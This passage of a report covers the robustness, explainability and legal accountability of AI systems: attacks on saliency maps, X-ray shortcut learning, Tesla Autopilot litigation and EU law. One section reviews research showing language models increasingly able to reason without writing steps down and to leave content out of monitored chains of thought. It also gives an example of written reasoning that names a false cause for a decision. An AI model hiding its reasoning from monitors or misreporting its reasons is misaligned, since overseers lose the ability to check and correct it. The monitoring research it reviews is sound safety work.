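3. They repeated this in up to 300 small steps, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit.
4. Among the altered photographs that kept their original label, they chose the one whose map had changed most.

One study tested three attribution methods on 512 ImageNet photographs. Even after random changes of 8 brightness steps per pixel, the original and new maps shared, on average, less than 30% of their 1,000 most important pixels. Deliberate attacks were far more effective at changing the maps. In a photograph of a truck, an attack moved the map's focus to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

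The figure for random changes overstates the problem for doctors, who look at regions rather than single pixels. Random noise changed which pixels ranked highest but mostly preserved the overall shape of the map, whereas the attacks moved whole regions.

Explanations based on training examples had the same weakness. Influence functions estimate which training images contributed most to a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues used them on 200 photographs of roses and sunflowers. After an attack, an average of only two of the five most influential training images remained in the top five.

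Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a way to measure this instability. If e(x) is the list of attribution scores for input x, the measure is

L(x) = max of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x.

A large L means that a small change in the input can produce a large change in the explanation. L has no ideal value, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use it only to compare methods. They found that LIME and SHAP were generally less stable than methods based on slopes. When they added random noise to a handwritten digit, the model's confidence hardly changed, but some of the explanations changed dramatically. They also searched for the small change to a photograph of a bull mastiff that would most alter the explanation. The model's confidence in the breed only went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, but the saliency maps before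 and after the change were very different.

The search took so much computation that the researchers ran it on only a few photographs of this size, so the dog example shows that this can happen but not how often it does. The networks in both studies are also old and small by current standards.

### Explanations that have to guide someone

Suppose a bank's model rates an applicant's income and savings out of 10, takes the lower rating as the score, and approves loans at 6 or above. A neural network can calculate this exactly.

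An applicant rated 5.0 for income and 5.1 for savings scores 5.0, and the bank refuses the loan. A small change in savings would not affect the score, so attribution by slopes assigns the refusal entirely to income. A month later, the ratings are 5.1 for income and 5.0 for savings. The score is still 5.0, but attribution now assigns the refusal entirely to savings. For these two points, L is at least 10, and would be at least 100 if the ratings differed by 0.01 instead of 0.1.

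If an applicant acts on the first explanation and raises the income rating to 6, the score is 5.1, so the bank refuses again. A counterfactual explanation works better here. The nearest successful application has 6 for both ratings, so the advice is to raise income by 1.0 and savings by 0.9. The advice given a month later is to raise income by 0.9 and savings by 1.0.

Counterfactual explanations can be unstable too. If the score were the higher of the two ratings, the quickest way to get approved would be to raise savings by 0.9 according to the first month's explanation, but to raise income by 0.9 according to the second's. This instability does less harm, because an applicant who follows either explanation gets the loan. However, the advice also has to stay valid for as long as it takes to follow. If the bank retrains its model in the meantime and the threshold rises to 6.5, neither change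 will be enough.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that doctors might use a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy, so an attacker who altered the map could misdirect the biopsy without changing the diagnosis. In the X-ray system, an attacker who couldn't remove a correct flag might move the box onto a harmless shadow. A radiologist who found nothing there might dismiss the alert, and a test of the model's predictions would not detect the attack.

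### How stable an explanation should be

An unstable explanation can still be correct. Ghorbani and colleagues note that a saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity both before and after an attack, and that the maps differ because the network behaves differently at the two inputs. The same is true of the loan model, where a small rise in income does help in the first month but not in the second. Smoothing out the difference would make the explanation steadier but less faithful to the model.

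Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer looking for faults wants to see everything that affected the output, including background noise. Someone who wants to understand the disease as well as the model needs the features that matter consistently across similar cases, so the explanation may have to be more stable than the model.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. A program that draws the same heat map over the lungs for every X-ray has L = 0, whatever the model is doing. A stability test therefore needs a separate check that the explanation matches how the model works, for example by changing the highlighted region and seeing whether the model's output changes.

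Requiring explanations to stay exactly the same within a fixed margin would also be too strict. Hornischer sketches how the theorem about robust behaviour extends to explainability, and the digit proof suggests why. If X-rays can change gradually from a left-sided tumour to a right-sided one, a box that must stay fixed within the margin would have to mark the left lung on all of them. A cap on L avoids this problem because it lets the box move a little at each step.

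### Finding shortcuts with explanations

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported models that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model to find out what it relied on. Like the earlier studies, they took positive and negative images from different sources. The 408 positive images came from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. The model could therefore use any systematic difference between the sources as a shortcut.

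The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. That drop suggested that the model was relying on a shortcut, but didn't show which one. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted possible shortcuts, such as arrows, the edges of the image, and the letters that radiographers add to mark the patient's left or right side.

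DeGrave and colleagues then tested these candidates by changing them. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the class that the new marker usually accompanied. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because patients' positions differed between the sources.

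They also produced a form of counterfactual explanation by training generative networks to make negative X-rays resemble positive ones, and the reverse. The networks changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they often added or removed side markers as well. The original model reliably assigned the altered images to their new class. Because the networks changed several things at once, these images can't show how much each change mattered, and the marker swap is better evidence of that.

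Testing at another hospital might have missed part of the problem. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray at both new and familiar hospitals. If more men than women have the disease in both places, the score of a model that relies on sex won't drop. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that only a minority of their model's performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They inferred this rather than measuring it directly, but they did rule out some other causes of the drop in performance. The drop persisted when they counted an image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, and when they used simpler models.

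A saliency map can reveal a problem with a model more easily than it can rule one out. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux found signs of bias from the choice of datasets even though the heat maps matched areas that radiologists consider important for COVID-19. If a map highlights a side marker, developers have something specific to test, but if it highlights the lungs, they still don't know what the model responds to inside them.

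Some shortcuts, such as differences in sharpness or contrast, affect the whole image, so a heat map is unlikely to reveal them. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests the data instead of the model, using "detectives", models that each respond to one possible shortcut. If a detective can separate positive from negative images, that shortcut is present in the data. The detectives found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. However, a detective finds only the shortcut it was built for, while a heat map can draw attention to one that nobody had thought of.

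Once developers know about a shortcut, they can change the training data. In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), models trained with more detailed annotations of the X-rays relied less on shortcuts than models trained with one label per image. They also did better on data from other sources and relied on more appropriate regions of the images.

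### Does either property bring the other?

Ghorbani and colleagues cite two 2017 studies in which networks that resisted attacks were also easier to interpret. Tsipras and colleagues likewise found that the features learned by robust models tend to match human perception better. Their artificial task, with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, suggests why. An ordinary classifier spreads its weight over the weak features, so its attribution map contains many tiny scores. The map of a classifier that resists attack has one clear entry because the classifier relies on the strong feature.

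However, a model with a clear map can still rely on the wrong feature. A side marker on an X-ray is large and bright, and changing each pixel by 3% won't erase it. Adversarial training against such changes therefore won't reduce a model's reliance on the marker, and might even make the model rely on it more than on faint signs of disease. The clearer map would make this shortcut easier to spot.

A model that resists attacks on its predictions can also still have unstable explanations. Suppose part of a model's score is 0.001 × sin(1000x). This part never changes the score by more than 0.002, but its slope varies between −1 and 1, so an explanation based on slopes can change completely while the prediction barely changes. For 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the input change that most affects the explanation with the one that most affects the prediction, and found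 that the two can point in unrelated directions. Adversarial training may well make saliency maps look more sensible to people, but looking sensible is not good evidence that the maps are accurate or hard to manipulate.

An explainable system is not necessarily robust. Anyone can read the weights of a linear model, and attribution by slopes gives the same explanation for every case, but an attacker can still reverse many of the model's decisions by changing every input feature slightly. Similarly, a rule that diagnoses COVID-19 whenever an X-ray has an arrow on it is fully explainable but would fail in almost any hospital.

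Robust systems aren't necessarily explainable either. Randomised smoothing can certify the answers of almost any classifier, including a deep network that nobody can interpret. A hospital could have a valid certificate for a model's reading of an X-ray and still not know whether the model had responded to a nodule or a side marker.

### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People can read it without special tools, and it helps produce the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), OpenAI reported that monitoring this reasoning can detect misbehaviour far more effectively than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) also recommended the method in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, but warned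 that it misses some misbehaviour and that its usefulness may be fragile.

A model's written reasoning is a dependable explanation of its answer only if the model needs that reasoning to reach the answer and the reasoning reflects the steps that mattered. Recent evidence casts doubt on both conditions. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

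In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for the models tested earlier. A model with this ability could do much of the work for an easier decision, such as a routine loan application, without writing it down.

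Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. In March 2026 OpenAI described their poor control as reassuring, in a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In UK AISI's tests, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests measured what models can do when instructed, not how often they leave out important steps in ordinary use. A model that can reason silently may still write down most of the important steps.

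The trend may continue as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better after initial training also tend to reason better without written steps. It also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder.

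Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative about its output. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a method that rewards this, measured by mutual information, the amount by which reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. Suppose a bank's model approves half of all applications, so the uncertainty before reading the reasoning is one bit. If a reader of the reasoning can predict 90% of approvals and 90% of refusals, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

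The method made reasoning easier to monitor in all three models with deliberately degraded reasoning. In models with ordinary reasoning, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. But reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without giving its real cause. If the bank's model refuses people because of their postcode and always writes "income too low" before a refusal, the mutual information is a full bit even though the explanation is false.

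The bank could check by changing only the postcode and running the application again, much as DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers. Because a language model's output can vary between runs, the bank would need to run each version several times. If the application succeeds far more often with one postcode than with another, the postcode affects the decision, regardless of what the model writes about income.

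## How does robustness bear on accountability?

If a bank finds that its model refuses people because of their postcode, someone still has to answer for the refusals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* distinguishes answering for a harm from legal liability, which mainly concerns who must pay for it. Answering for a decision requires four things: a standard the system should have met, a record of what happened, a way to reconstruct why it happened, and someone with the power to prevent or repair the harm. Robustness supplies part of the standard and makes reconstruction easier, but it doesn't create records or give anyone the power to prevent or repair harm.

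### What robustness can supply

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computerised societies. The first, which she called the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems responsible for the whole. The other three are that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that companies own software without accepting liability for it.

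Robustness helps accountability most by weakening the excuse that bugs are inevitable. Every X-ray system misses some nodules, so a provider can always call the latest miss unavoidable. A stated tolerance limits how often it can use this excuse. If the system caught 80% of visible nodules in testing and the provider promised that this rate would fall by at most three percentage points on four named machines, a rate below 77% on any of them breaks the promise.

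But one patient's missed nodule isn't enough to prove that the provider broke a promise about a rate. Even if the true rate is exactly 77%, a hospital that checks 100 visible nodules will find 70 or fewer flagged about one time in 15. If it checks 500 and finds 350 or fewer flagged, chance is a very poor explanation, because at that rate such a result would occur less than once in a thousand checks. Proving a breach therefore requires the records of many patients, which the hospital and the provider hold but the injured patient does not.

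Of the things accountability requires, robustness contributes least to the power to act on a problem. When a model used in a hospital has a problem, the provider can change the model and the hospital can stop using it, but the radiologist who first notices the problem may be unable to do either.

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, proposed a standard called procedural regularity, which an organisation can meet even if its answers are wrong. The organisation settles its rules before it knows whom they will affect, then applies the same rules to everyone. It can prove this with a cryptographic commitment, a short code that it calculates from the rules and publishes in advance. An inspector who later sees the rules can recalculate the code to check that nobody changed them. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a decision followed the rules without revealing them.

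The code should cover the random seed too. The loan system approves one borderline applicant in 70% of runs. A lender who wanted to refuse that applicant could try ten seeds, with a 97% chance that at least one would produce a refusal, and record only that seed. Every rerun would then repeat the refusal, making the rigged decision look regular.

### One missed nodule, three causes

Suppose the X-ray system fails to flag a visible nodule in March, the image waits in the ordinary queue, and a doctor finds cancer in September. Three causes could explain the miss, and the evidence could point to different people depending on the cause.

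| Cause | Evidence against the developer | Evidence against the hospital | Evidence against an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar scanner | The provider listed the machine as supported, or the software accepted an unlisted machine without a warning | Staff connected an unlisted machine or ignored a warning | None |
| Tampered image | The file changed on the provider's server | The file changed in an archive that staff had left poorly protected | Access records show an intruder altering the file |
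| Different answer on rerun | The provider changed the version without notice, or one version varies more than promised | Staff changed the threshold | An intruder altered the model |

Even a clear record of which scanner took the image may not show what caused the miss. Suppose the system catches 80% of visible nodules on familiar machines and 60% on the new one. Out of 100 nodules, it misses 40 on the new machine, but it would have missed about 20 of those anyway, so the chance that the scanner caused this particular miss is only about half. That would not be enough in Florida. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which concerns a car crash, applies law under which a product claim fails if the probabilities are at best evenly balanced. Better evidence would come from altering the patient's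 image to mimic a familiar machine and running it through the version of the system used in March. If the system then flags the nodule, the scanner probably caused the miss.

Whoever tampers with an image is to blame but may never be identified. Who else is accountable depends partly on the size of the change. If the attacker altered each pixel by less than 1%, and the provider claimed its system could withstand changes that small, the provider bears some responsibility. If the attacker painted over the nodule, no model could have found it, and the main issue is the hospital's control over its files.

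Engineers sometimes ignore the difference between an attack and an accident. In *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Balta and colleagues (2024) count any input that may lead to unintended output as an attack. They do so because motives are often ambiguous and a curious user can trigger the same failure as a criminal. This is sensible for designing defences, but assigning accountability requires distinguishing attacks from accidents. They also expect some attacks to succeed, so they judge a system largely by how its developers investigate and report incidents. A single successful attack is therefore weak evidence that the developer was careless, while a second success by the same method months later is much stronger evidence.

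When a rerun gives a different answer, comparing its score with the logged one narrows down the cause. Rounding can move an X-ray classifier's score only slightly, so it could plausibly explain a change from 0.4999 to 0.5001 across a threshold of 0.5. If the rerun gives 0.62 instead, somebody has probably changed the model, the image or the settings.

### Why the log can matter more than a rerun

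Rerunning a system shows what it does today, which may differ from what it did in a patient's case in March. The provider may have withdrawn the old version, and an agent that searched the web would find different pages. Even when nothing has changed, random sampling can produce a different result. If a lender's system approves a borderline applicant in 70% of runs but refused the original application, a rerun would probably approve it, and an investigator could mistake the correctly recorded refusal for a clerical error.

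A useful log for the X-ray system would contain the image or a code calculated from it, the scanner, the software version, the score, the threshold and the time. It should also record who opened the alert, because rerunning the model could not show that a radiologist had dismissed a flag on the nodule.

Reruns are still needed to find out what would have happened under other conditions, such as with a familiar scanner. The provider therefore has to keep the old version of the model as well as the log. The comparison is much easier to interpret if the model's output is replicable.

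Detailed records can also clear a manufacturer. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, federal investigators found that a driver whose Tesla hit a house in Texas, killing a woman, had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the car's driver-assistance system. Without evidence of the pedal's position, people might easily have blamed the software.

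### The crash on Card Sound Road

A Florida lawsuit against Tesla shows how responsibility can shift when people use a system outside its stated conditions. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, with Tesla's Autopilot on. Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed, limited the car to 45 mph on such roads. McGee raised the speed to 62 mph with the accelerator, dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

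The car's software had detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the Chevrolet. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, it gave no warning of these obstacles and never applied the emergency brakes. The two sides disputed whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the braking, and the victims' own crash expert did not conclude that the brakes should have come on automatically. A higher detection rate would not have helped, because the system had already detected the obstacles.

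An automated system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is supposed to work. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to use "only on highways and limited-access roads with a fully attentive driver". Card Sound Road was not that kind of road, but the software let McGee switch Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that this mismatch between the manual and the software was one of the two design defects the court allowed a jury to consider.

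Tesla had a strong argument that the driver alone was to blame. McGee admitted that it was his job to watch the road, that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, and that he had been looking down. One of the victims' experts conceded that she couldn't know whether he would have put down his phone in a car without Autopilot.

The victims' lawyers pointed to what Tesla knew. In three months of ownership, McGee had received 23 "strikeouts", Autopilot's penalty for inattention. After a strikeout, he often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and switched the system on again. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access. After a fatal crash in 2016, federal investigators had also recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, limit automated control to the conditions they had designed it for. Tesla contends that the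 road-safety regulator rejected the recommendation.

In June 2025 the judge, Beth Bloom, let the design claims go to trial. She held that an injury can have several legal causes, and that McGee's admission of fault did not make him the only cause. In August the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supported" it.

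Tesla's appeal is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July 2026 the Chamber, a business lobby, and other business groups asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict. They object to a duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. That objection is reasonable for a manufacturer that follows common practice, but it is less persuasive against limits on where Autopilot works, because federal investigators had recommended such limits years before the trial.

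The result might have been very different if McGee had been the plaintiff. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* notes that most fatal Autopilot crashes kill the driver, and that with the same division of blame, a driver would recover nothing in most states. A stated boundary can therefore protect a company against claims by the person who crosses it, but not against claims by a bystander.

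The case also shows why access to logs matters, because the victims couldn't use the crash data for years even though it existed. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla told the victims' lawyers it didn't have crucial data from the crash. A hacker working for the victims then recovered the data from a chip in the car, and Tesla later said in court that its servers had held it all along. According to Electrek (2025), the victims' crash expert testified that Tesla had received the data within minutes of the crash.

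### Glare, dust and late warnings

Poor visibility is a more direct test of robustness, because a car is bound to encounter glare and dust on the roads it is meant for. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that uses only cameras to detect its surroundings. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras' view had deteriorated or warned the driver only just before impact.

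A camera system can't see through everything, so the standard here is mainly whether it notices when visibility is bad and hands over in time. Tesla estimates that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes. It began developing that update in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. If so, nine is a minimum, and nobody can calculate a reliable failure rate from it.

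In March 2026 the agency moved the investigation to an engineering analysis. Chakraborty (2026), in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, reports that the analysis covers 3.2 million cars and is required before the agency can seek a recall. Moving to this stage does not mean the agency has found the cars defective.

### Software under the EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) weakens Nissenbaum's fourth barrier, ownership without liability. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the rules cover only products that first go on sale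 or into use after 9 December 2026.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, its cybersecurity requirements and the effect of any ability to keep learning. A manual that forbids side-view X-rays would therefore count in the provider's favour, but a court could still find a defect if hospitals often send such images by mistake and the software gives them a normal score.

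A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. It loses that defence if the defect comes from software or updates under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A provider whose retrained model starts missing nodules therefore can't use the original model's quality as a defence. If the provider supplies a safety update and the hospital doesn't install it, responsibility may shift to the hospital. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

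The European Union also addressed the problem of hidden evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. The second presumption could help the patient whose scanner had only an even chance of being the cause, though an even chance alone may not count as likely.

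If a defect and a third party's actions, such as an attack, together cause damage, the third party's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim. A provider whose system has a security defect could therefore have to compensate the patient in full even though someone else tampered with the image.

The directive has two important gaps for AI. It covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so an applicant unfairly denied a loan gets nothing from it. And a company can disclose only the evidence it has, so separate duties to keep logs are important.

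### Can a target hide a bad decision?

Robustness targets can let a firm present a failure of governance as a technical one. Tesla could describe the Card Sound Road crash as a failure to brake at a junction and promise better software. But people at Tesla also decided which roads Autopilot would work on and what to do about a driver with 23 strikeouts, and detection rates don't measure those decisions. Better performance might even make such decisions matter more, because drivers can become complacent when automation seems highly reliable, as the head of the federal crash investigators acknowledged.

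Setting the target means deciding who bears the risk. For every 10,000 patients with visible nodules, a permitted loss of three percentage points means 300 more missed nodules, and those patients had no say in that decision. Teichmann makes a similar point about bias and privacy in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*. The Act sets no numerical threshold for acceptable bias or loss of privacy, and weighing AI's benefits against people's rights takes political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis.

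Companies can also choose which numbers to publish. In a June 2026 letter to the regulator, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) cited a Reuters investigation and accused Tesla of promoting Full Self-Driving with misleading and incomplete safety statistics.

But abandoning targets would make evasion easier, because a company could call any failure unforeseeable. The objection is strongest against targets that a provider sets, measures and reports on alone. A hospital could instead agree on the target with the provider, calculate the results from its own logs, and name the person who must act on them. For example, its medical director might have to switch the system off for any machine whose detection rate falls below 77%. If the director sees a rate of 70% and leaves the system running, the hospital can't dismiss the next missed nodule as a software error.

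## What does EU law require, and how can compliance be tested?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be robust, but it doesn't specify how robust or how to measure robustness. The standards that should supply these details are late, and the EU has postponed these requirements until December 2027 at the earliest. Without a standard on robustness, providers have to choose their own tests and thresholds and be able to defend them.

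### The five paragraphs of Article 15

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that other EU laws regulate and that an outside body must assess before sale. The X-ray system would normally fall into this group because it is a medical device. A system can also be high-risk because it poses a significant risk to people's health, safety or rights in a listed area, such as education, employment or law enforcement. The list also includes systems that assess creditworthiness.

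Article 15 applies to both groups. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) analyses the article's five paragraphs.

1. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently in those respects throughout its lifecycle.
2. The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance.
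3. The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics behind the figure, in the instructions for use.
4. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, which may include backup plans. If the system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs.
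5. The system must be resilient to unauthorised people who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must include measures against data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and "model flaws".

Paragraph 4 covers abnormal inputs and paragraph 5 covers attacks. No paragraph deals specifically with replicable output. The closest requirement is consistent performance in paragraph 1, but a system with a steady detection rate can still flag the same images differently from one run to the next. The word "inconsistencies" in paragraph 4 might cover that case.

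Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers what level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested the system for and what level they can expect. The provider must also disclose known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. For example, a provider that knows its X-ray system misses more nodules in images from mobile machines has to tell the hospital. Article 13 mentions metrics only for accuracy, but the duty is better read as requiring a measure of robustness too, rather than a description in words alone, because a tested level means little without a measure.

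### Accidents, attacks and the required level

According to Nolte and colleagues, robustness in the Act concerns unintentional causes of failure, while cybersecurity concerns deliberate ones. The EU expert group's 2019 guidelines had included resistance to attack in technical robustness, but the Commission separated the two in its 2021 draft of the Act. One recital, an explanatory passage before the Act's articles, still uses the older meaning of robustness.

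The split also conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which counts accidental events as cyber threats. A certificate under that law can show that an AI system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so it isn't clear how far such a certificate has to address accidents.

The wording also suggests different levels of duty, since a system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues think the stricter wording may reflect the provider's greater control over unintentional failures. That explanation is plausible for a software bug but less so for a new scanner, which the hospital chooses and the provider may never have seen.

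Paragraph 1 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness, which seems easier to meet than paragraph 4's "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues reconcile the two by treating paragraph 4 as a more specific version of paragraph 1. They add that other articles limit the duty. Providers must consider the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, balance the requirements against each other, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level rather than to zero.

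These limits are necessary because maximum resilience could make a system worse. Suppose the X-ray system catches 80% of visible nodules on familiar machines and 77% on a new one. Extra training narrows the gap from three points to one, but lowers the detection rates to 76% and 75%. The system is now more robust by this measure, but it misses more nodules on both the familiar machines and the new one.

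### What counts as consistent performance

The Act defines neither "consistent" nor "lifecycle". Nolte and colleagues note that researchers often measure stability over time by the variance of a score, so low variance could count as consistency, but variance ignores the order of the results. Detection rates of 82%, 81%, 80%, 79% and 78% in five successive months have the same variance as rates of 80%, 78%, 82%, 79% and 81%, although the first system is probably getting worse and the second is only fluctuating. A consistency test should therefore limit the variance, check for a trend and set a minimum level.

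Nolte and colleagues warn of "robustness hacking", in which a provider picks the measure that makes its system look most stable. For example, the X-ray model's ranking score barely fell at a new hospital while its detection of fluid in the lungs collapsed, so a provider could hide the failure by reporting only the ranking score. Choosing the measure before running the test would make this harder.

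### Testing a system when the research is about models

Most robustness research tests models, but Article 15 regulates whole systems. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers have to assess each component separately and then combine the results.

Suppose the X-ray model catches 80% of nodules on every machine, but the software that converts image files fails on 5% of the files from one machine. If these failures are unrelated to whether a patient has a nodule, the system catches 0.95 × 80% = 76% of nodules on that machine. A test of the model alone would not reveal this loss. The failures may do little harm if the system sends every unreadable file straight to a radiologist, which is the kind of backup plan paragraph 4 encourages.

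Multiplying the components' results works only when their failures are unrelated. If the converter fails mostly on large files, and very ill patients have more large files, the real loss could be greater than the calculated loss. Providers should therefore also test the complete system from scanner to worklist.

### Feedback loops, flaws and organisational measures

The rule on feedback loops applies to systems that keep learning after release. A fixed model can also change its surroundings, as a readmission model does when its predictions lead a hospital to offer extra care. Nolte and colleagues think paragraph 1 may still require providers of fixed models to deal with such effects, because they can reduce accuracy.

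They are less sure what the Act means by "model flaws". Data poisoning and adversarial examples exploit models that work normally, whereas a flaw usually means a programming mistake. They suggest reading the term as any flaw that lets someone exploit a vulnerability specific to AI. To identify such a vulnerability, they propose imagining that the model is replaced with fixed rules written by people. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. A pixel change that exploits the X-ray model's learned weights would probably count as specific to AI, but a stolen password to the image archive would not, because the thief could still get in.

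Paragraph 4 requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The omission is odd because a hospital's security depends heavily on who can alter its image files. Deployers must take organisational measures to use the system as instructed, which partly fills the gap, so the provider should include access controls in its instructions.

### General-purpose models

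Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to significantly affect public health, safety, rights or society. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models against attacks, document the tests, and ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity. The EU's rules on AI models became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026).

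Article 55 doesn't require robustness to unintentional problems, and Nolte and colleagues found no such duty for any general-purpose model. The Act gives no reason for the omission. They suggest it may result from the negotiations, since the first draft did not cover these models. They also consider whether "adequate" means less than "appropriate", but the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act each use one word for both.

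A language model doesn't breach Article 55 by giving a different answer when someone rewords a question. If a bank's high-risk loan system uses the same model, Article 15 applies to the system, and the system's provider has to deal with the instability. That provider may know little about how the model works and may be unable to change it. Regulating the system makes sense because the effect of an error depends on how the model is used, but this works only if the model's developer shares enough information with the provider.

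### When the duties begin

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems because the standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone system in a listed area | Loan assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
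| Regulated product or its safety component | X-ray system | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit on the market is enough to exempt a model, so a provider that sells its first X-ray system in July 2028 can keep selling the same model after August without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption spares providers from redesigning old products, but it could also discourage improvements, because a provider that substantially redesigns a fragile model would have to meet all the requirements.

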